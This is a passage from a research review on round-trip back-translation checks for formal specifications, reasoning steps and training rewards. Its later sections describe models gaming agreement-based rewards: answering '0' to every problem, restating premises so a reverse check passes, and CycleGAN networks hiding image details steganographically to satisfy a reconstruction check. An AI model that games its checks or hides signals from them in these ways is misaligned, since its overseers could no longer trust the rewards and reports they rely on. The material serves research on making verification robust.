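The round trip beat the better-informed direct judge by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful items, including those that nobody had edited, so it was not limited to the controls. On Dafny, the round trip also caught slightly more wrong items. On Lean, detection of wrong items fell from 95.9% with the direct judge to 88.4% with the round trip, while acceptance of faithful items rose from about 70% to 87%. The round trip can therefore be a worse filter despite its higher overall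 score. If half of a collection of Lean statements were faithful, about 94% of those accepted by the direct judge would be faithful, compared with 88% of those accepted by the round trip.

### What hiding the source contributes

To measure the value of the blind first step, the researchers let the back-translating model read the requirement. Detection of wrong items fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while acceptance of faithful items stayed the same or rose. Silent repair would produce this pattern, since a model that has read the requirement can describe what the specification should guarantee instead of what it does guarantee. The overall score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, because fewer false rejections partly offset the extra false acceptances.

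Hiding the requirement cannot prevent every repair. If a specification has a familiar purpose, a model could fill in what such specifications usually contain, much as Oksanen's fine-tuned translator restored "must".

Showing the judge the specification as well as the description also lowered the score, by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejected more faithful items. Removing the back-translation from this variant lowered the score by another 2.8 to 6.0 points, and in all four languages the variant then scored below the direct judge that had the list. Withholding some of the harmless rewrites from the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not simply giving the judge the answers for the controls.

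VeryTrace applies the same idea to reasoning. Before one model translates a chain, another extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the chain. A translator that extracted them with the chain in view might leave out a constraint that the reasoning had violated. When Zhong and colleagues combined the two stages into one call, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 88.4% on robot planning. It also fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on the competition problems, though that is a difference of only one problem. On the family puzzles, it rose from 69.3% to 70.7%. Hiding the reasoning seems most useful when a problem contains explicit conditions that a translator could leave out.

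### Stronger judges gain less

The benefit in *claimcheck* depended heavily on the judge. The scores are averages across the four languages, and Haiku wrote all the back-translations. In this variant of the round trip, the judge also sees the specification, so the last column may understate what the full method could do.

| Judge | Direct | Direct with the list | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 61.9% | 64.6% | 81.3% |
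| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

The round trip raised DeepSeek's score by almost 17 points over its better-informed direct judgments, and Gemini's by 0.2. Gemini's two scores differed by no more than a point on any language. A single direct call to Gemini with the list also scored higher than the full round trip with Sonnet as the judge, which averaged 90.1%. On this test, changing the judge helped more than adding a reverse pass.

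The back-translation may help weak judges by giving them a plain-English interpretation of the formal notation. The direct judges had to answer yes or no without any instruction to reason first, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, so they had to interpret the notation and compare it with the requirement at the same time. Letting the judge reason at length might provide some of the same benefit, but the researchers did not test this.

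### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies differ in which method won and in how strict the round trip was. The round trip was much stricter than the direct judge in Mathesis but usually more lenient in *claimcheck*. Instructions probably explain some of this difference. An earlier version of *claimcheck* instructed its judge to be strict and to report a mismatch when in doubt. In the tested version, the judge decides whether the two texts express the same guarantee, and its instructions list differences that do not matter. With a harsh comparison measure, an otherwise useful round trip could easily reject half of the faithful statements.

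The direct judges also had different instructions. The one in Mathesis had to break each statement into parts and reason about them, which makes it a stronger baseline than a judge that only answers yes or no. Weak models alone probably don't explain why the round trip did worse than direct judging in Mathesis, since the weakest judges in the later study gained the most from the round trip. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the back-translations in Mathesis, and a faulty back-translation can make a faithful statement look wrong.

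Part of the disagreement could also come from the two studies using different scores. Mathesis uses F1, which measures how well a method identifies faithful statements but does not count the unfaithful ones it correctly rejects, whereas macro recall gives both groups equal weight. The published precision and recall imply that the round trip in Mathesis would have beaten the direct judge on macro recall if more than about 60% of the statements were faithful. A share that high is quite possible, since Yu and colleagues describe keeping "some" wrong statements in the test.

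Finally, Mathesis used mistakes that models had made, while most of the mistakes in the later study were planted. Negated theorems, which are easy to spot, made up 92% of the wrong items in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested direct judges on both kinds of error in Lean statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84.5% of the planted errors but only 49.0% of the natural ones. GPT-5.2 caught 89.9% and 87.2%, though it also rejected many faithful statements in the benchmark of natural errors. Such comparisons are noisy, as the paper warns, because the benchmarks contain different proportions of wrong statements, but a judge's success with planted errors is still a poor guide to its success with real ones.

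Monty's developers found little difference between direct judging and comparing back-translations, and both were weak.

### From specifications to reasoning steps

These results carry over only partly to reasoning in ordinary language. A faithful specification means the same as the requirement, so a full description of the specification should recover the requirement. A valid reasoning step, however, can discard information, as the step about Mia's full fare discards her exact age. Most of the round trip's advantage on specifications came from accepting more faithful ones. On reasoning steps, lost information would reduce that advantage by causing the check to reject valid steps.

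The reverse pass also works differently in the two methods. When a model describes a specification that contains a reversed rule, the reversal appears in the description, where the judge can notice it. But a model asked to reconstruct a premise from "It rained" and the rule about wet streets produces the original premise, so the error no longer shows. The 4.2 to 6.0 points are therefore very weak evidence of whether Abductive Agreement would beat a direct judge.

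The practice of hiding text that might bias a model could carry over. In a deductive step, this text is usually the conclusion. One model could receive only the premises and write down what follows, and a second could compare the result with the conclusion under test. Sprague and colleagues did something similar for their automatic proof score. Given only the rule about rain and a wet street, a careful model would not conclude that it rained, so this check would catch the converse error. It would also catch a believable but unsupported conclusion, unless the first model supplied the same conclusion from general knowledge.

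Premises have many consequences, so the model may write down a different one from the step's conclusion. A neutral question would narrow the choice without revealing the claimed answer. For the step about rain, the model could receive the two premises and the question "Did it rain?", with "cannot be determined" as a possible answer. This is a direct check with the conclusion hidden, and it takes only one call if the answers are easy to compare. A fair test would compare it with Abductive Agreement and an ordinary direct judge on the same labelled steps, using the same model and the same amount of computing time.

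## Round-trip agreement in training

When a round-trip check filters a model's output, a false acceptance spoils one result and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also use the check to train the model, by training it on examples that pass, rewarding it whenever its output passes, or teaching it to solve problems in both directions. The model can then learn to make the errors that the check misses.

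### Selecting training examples

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a round trip to turn existing mathematics problems into new ones with known answers. It hides a number in a problem, adds the original answer as a fact, and makes the hidden number the new unknown. In one reversed problem, Jim spends 36 hours on television and reading, and the task is to find the number of weeks. The original problem gives that number as 4, so nobody has to label the new problem.

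The new problem may still be unusable. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes each problem, then tries to solve it in a separate call that doesn't include the hidden number. The method rejects a problem if it gives the answer away, has more than one answer, or if Gemini's answer differs from the hidden number. The uniqueness test should reject a reversed egg problem, for example, because many totals leave 2 eggs over. A subtler case is a leak in a problem that asks how many ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. If the 3 is hidden, a solver can still find it by counting the names.

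This use of a round trip is comparatively safe because the original answers come from labelled datasets, so their correctness doesn't depend on a model's reasoning. The check tests whether the new problem makes sense.

To test whether such problems help, Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 GSM8K problems. They trained each model once with two copies of every problem and once with every problem plus its reversed version. Training with reversed problems gave higher scores in 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark by the paper's count (its published scores give 18), with an average advantage of about 0.9 percentage points. On GSM8K, training with duplicates gave higher scores for three of the four models. Zhao and colleagues also chose the best saved version of each model using the same benchmarks they reported, which makes such a small advantage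 harder to trust.

An older example of selection is Lean Workbook, a 2024 collection of competition-style problems in Lean. Its developers had a model translate each Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem. Any wrong Lean statement that passes this comparison becomes training data.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) addresses inconsistencies between a model's answers and its judgments of them. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but judged "7+8=15" to be false. Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B, an open model, write answers and then judge them, and trained it on the cases where the two agreed. They repeated this process for three rounds in total. For some tasks, they asked for deliberately wrong answers half the time so that the model couldn't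 appear consistent by approving everything. The method selects training data in the same way as a round-trip check, although it isn't strictly one, because the second query judges the answer instead of recovering the question.

Average agreement over six tasks rose from 65% to 94%. On addition and subtraction, the selection raised the share of right answers in the data from 66% to 83% for the 30-billion-parameter model, but only from 39.3% to 42.7% for a 7-billion-parameter version. Most of the answers the smaller model learned from were therefore wrong, and training lowered its accuracy from 39% to 37%.

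### Errors that survive each round

Repeated selection favours whatever passes, including errors that the check cannot see. Take the earlier illustrative numbers, in which half of all steps are valid and a fifth of the invalid ones contain an error that always passes. Suppose that after each round of training, the model produces the same mix of steps as the examples it learned from:

| Rounds of training | Steps that pass | Valid steps | Steps with an error that always passes |
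|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 69% | 17% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 85% | 71% | 28% |
| 5 | 88% | 62% | 38% |

The pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that number would keep training after the second round, when the model has started to get worse. The shares of valid steps are the same as if the original steps had passed one, two, three or five checks. But training has put the errors into the model, so it will make them even when nobody is filtering its output.

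One of the tasks Li and colleagues used followed a similar pattern, though real training doesn't copy its examples this exactly. The model had to change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total became 52. Over three rounds, agreement rose from 71.2% to 82.4%, then 96.9% and 97.0%. Answer accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round, then fell to 62.5% and 47.5%. The model's accuracy at judging equations stayed between 95% and 97%, so the cause of the fall isn't obvious. On the other five tasks, accuracy after three rounds was close to or above its starting level.

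### Learning to reason in both directions

A model can also learn from reversed problems without any reward for agreement. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RevThink, a method in which a large teacher model writes training examples for a smaller student model. The teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solves a question, writes a backward version of it, and solves that too. If the original question asks how many apples John and Emma have together when John has 3 and Emma has 2, the backward question asks how many John has when they have 5 together and Emma has 2.

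Chen and colleagues kept an example only if the forward solution reached the known correct answer and the teacher judged the backward solution consistent with the original question. The student then learned three tasks together: solving the original question, writing the backward question, and solving the backward question. The student reasoned only forwards when answering test questions, so the method did not slow down its answers.

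Across eight sets of questions, RevThink raised the average accuracy of Mistral-7B from 50.6% to 63.2% and that of Gemma-7B from 46.8% to 61.2%. Much of this gain comes from having a good teacher, since training on two of the teacher's forward solutions to each question gave averages of 57.5% for Mistral and 56.7% for Gemma. The backward material therefore added about 5 points. About half of that came from a single set of questions for each model, on dates for Mistral and on tables for Gemma. On GSM8K, where reversing a problem is most natural, the backward material added 1.8 points for Mistral and nothing for Gemma.

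Training on different parts of the material shows which of them helped:

| Student learned | StrategyQA | ANLI | GSM8K | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward solutions only | 52.4% | 38.8% | 54.7% | 50.1% |
| Forward solutions only | 69.4% | 44.9% | 57.1% | 48.5% |
| Forward solutions and writing backward questions | 70.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| All three | 73.4% | 48.6% | 60.6% | 70.4% |

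Training Mistral on backward solutions alone improved its accuracy only on the date questions, where it had scored 39.6% before training. It made no difference on GSM8K and lowered accuracy slightly on StrategyQA. On ANLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 38.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that backward questions differ too much from the test questions.

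### Rewarding a model for recovering the input

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, a rule scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rule usually compares each answer with a known correct one. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known answer with a round trip. It hides a number in the question and rewards the model if it can recover that number from its own final answer and the rest of the question.

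In one geometry problem, the model proposed the answers 468, 108 and 312. When it worked backwards from 468, the right answer, it recovered the hidden number 69.1% of the time, but it never recovered the number from either wrong answer.

She and colleagues first removed questions that would give misleading rewards. They sampled up to 32 answers to each question and kept a reversed question only if exactly one distinct answer led back to the hidden number. This removes problems like Joan's dimes, where both 1.9 and 190 lead back to the 4. The filter doesn't guarantee that the remaining answer is right. If the model misreads the discount on the jacket in both directions, 40 leads back to the original price and 48 doesn't, so the question is kept and training rewards the misreading.

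Four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gained an average of 6.4 points on four mathematics competitions. Each score is reportedly averaged over 32 attempts, but all of these models' scores on the two AIME competitions match a whole number of problems out of 30, which such averages would rarely do. If the scores come from single attempts, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Removing the filter on questions lowered two of the models' scores by 3.6 and 5.4 points, about half of one model's gain and most of the other's.

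The best evidence for the round-trip reward comes from She and colleagues, who trained another model on the same questions, once with that reward and once with known correct answers. Accuracy rose at nearly the same pace and reached about 35% in both cases. For carefully filtered arithmetic questions, rewarding a model for recovering a number can work almost as well as rewarding it for a correct answer.

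These results concern final answers. She et al., Chen et al. and Zhao et al. did not measure whether training made individual steps more valid. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would earn the full reward under DuPO, just as it would with an answer key.

### The advantage of restating the premises

DuPO's reverse pass works from the final answer, which is usually a single number. Rewarding round trips on reasoning steps would give the model far more freedom, because it could write whatever makes the premises easiest to recover. Consider three steps from "Everyone over 12 pays the full fare" and "Mia is 13":

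- Mia pays the full fare.
- Mia is 13, and everyone over 12 pays the full fare.
- Mia is 13, everyone over 12 pays the full fare, and Mia travels free.

The first step is the useful one, but the reverse pass will probably recover only that Mia is over 12. The second just repeats the premises, so the reverse pass can copy whichever premise the check hides word for word from the conclusion, and the comparison gives a perfect score. The third contradicts what the premises entail but also gets a perfect score, because the false part doesn't interfere with copying the rest.

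Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, scores each attempt in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight steps, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Six draw the useful conclusion, but only one of these passes, because the reverse pass happens to guess 13. The other two repeat the premises, and both pass. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing step scores +1.29 and each failing step scores −0.77. The useful steps average −0.43, while the repetitions get +1.29. Training therefore makes the model repeat its premises more and draw fewer conclusions.

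Used as a filter, the same check would only have discarded five good steps. A rule against copying would prevent the most obvious repetition, but the model could still earn the reward by paraphrasing.

### Hidden copies in images

The best-documented case of a system learning to satisfy a round trip in an unintended way involves images. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. If F is the first network and G the second, training reduces

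||G(F(x)) − x|| + ||F(G(y)) − y||

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and each term measures how far an image is from its round-trip copy. Two further networks push the generated images to look like real maps and photographs.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. That area looked solid grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. The first network had encoded them in the map as tiny colour variations, which the second network had learned to decode. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this internal steganography, meaning that the networks concealed one image inside another.

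To confirm this, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps. Changes of about 3 levels on a 256-level scale, too small to see, ruined the reconstruction, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. Smooth changes over larger areas had little effect, so the second network was relying mostly on the hidden signal rather than the visible map.

The cause is similar to the problem with Mia's age. A map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so the same map fits many photographs, and a reverse pass can't recover the original from the visible map alone. Training required recovery anyway, and hiding the details in the map was a way to achieve it. Language models have an easier option because they can state the missing details openly.

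### Models that exploit agreement

Evidence from language models comes mainly from rewards for agreement among a model's own answers. Like round-trip rewards, these don't check answers against known ones, but they involve no round trip. A majority-vote reward, for example, goes to every answer that matches the most common one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn this reward by answering "0" to every problem.

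*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a similar outcome. In a problem about finding the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, a model trained on majority votes correctly worked out 109 + 33 = 142, then wrote that the value was 0. Another model, rewarded for being certain about each next word, repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Both models' accuracy improved early in training and then collapsed.

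The same experiments tested ways to prevent the collapse. One was to reword each question and use the majority answer to one version as the answer key for the other. Another was to take the key from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes only slowly. At each update, the teacher keeps at least 99% of its old parameters and takes the rest from the model in training. These are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems after training on a set of about 14,000 questions:

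| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.9% | 46.9% | 35.0% |
| Reworded question | 57.4% | 51.0% | 36.1% |
| Slow teacher | 61.3% | 58.1% | 39.0% |
| Both | 61.3% | 58.4% | 38.9% |
| Known correct answers | 65.0% | 60.6% | 40.7% |

Rewording prevented collapse on another training set but not on these questions. The slow teacher prevented it here and closed about half or more of the gap between majority voting and known answers.

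A teacher that never changed scored an average of 2.0 points below the slow teacher and only 0.7 points above majority voting in 16 comparisons across two models and two training sets. A fixed teacher can't adapt to what the model has learned to exploit, but it can't improve either, so the model keeps learning from the teacher's early mistakes.

### Keeping the reward tied to validity

These results are only a rough guide to whether a fixed reverse model would help, since the teacher answers the same question instead of recovering a premise. The image experiments give a reason to think it would. As training went on, the second CycleGAN network responded to smaller and smaller hidden signals, which suggests that it was adapting to the first, something a fixed reverse model couldn't do.

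After training, Chu and colleagues left the second network unchanged and searched for maps that would make it produce a chosen photograph. They could make almost any map do this with an invisible adjustment. That network had already learned to read hidden signals, so an independent one might be harder to fool. But a model trained against any fixed checker for long enough could still find the checker's weaknesses.

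The JPEG result suggests paraphrasing each text output before the reverse pass. Paraphrasing might destroy a hidden code, but a paraphrase of Mia's third step would still contain both premises and the false claim about her fare.

Rewarding the reasoning that leads up to an answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* gives higher rewards to solutions whose intermediate stages already point to their own final answer and seldom to others. On a test of competition problems, this method brought Llama-3.2-3B to 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for training with known answers. But a model that misreads a question in its first sentence and sticks to that misreading would also look consistent, and this study, too, measured only final answers.

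A safer approach is to reward the checker for correct verdicts. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, train a model to check solutions both forwards, from the premises to the conclusion, and backwards, from the answer to the conditions of the problem. The model receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the solution's known correctness and −1 if it doesn't, so agreement between the two directions isn't rewarded by itself. Choosing among 128 solutions per problem, the trained 4-billion-parameter checker picked a correct one for 79.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 72.4% for an untrained reasoning model of the same size.

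Another risk of training one model to both answer and check is that the model could raise its score by making its answers easier to approve. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to separate the two tasks, in which the reward for answering changes only how the model writes its answers and the reward for checking changes only how it scores them. The checking reward also depends on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, so the model doesn't benefit from approving everything.

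Both methods need known answers for at least some problems, a requirement that round-trip rewards were meant to avoid. A developer could combine a small set of verified answers with a larger number of round-trip rewards, but none of these studies measured how well that works. For rewards on single steps, the verified examples would need labels showing whether each step is valid, because correct final answers can't show whether the model has started to restate its premises.
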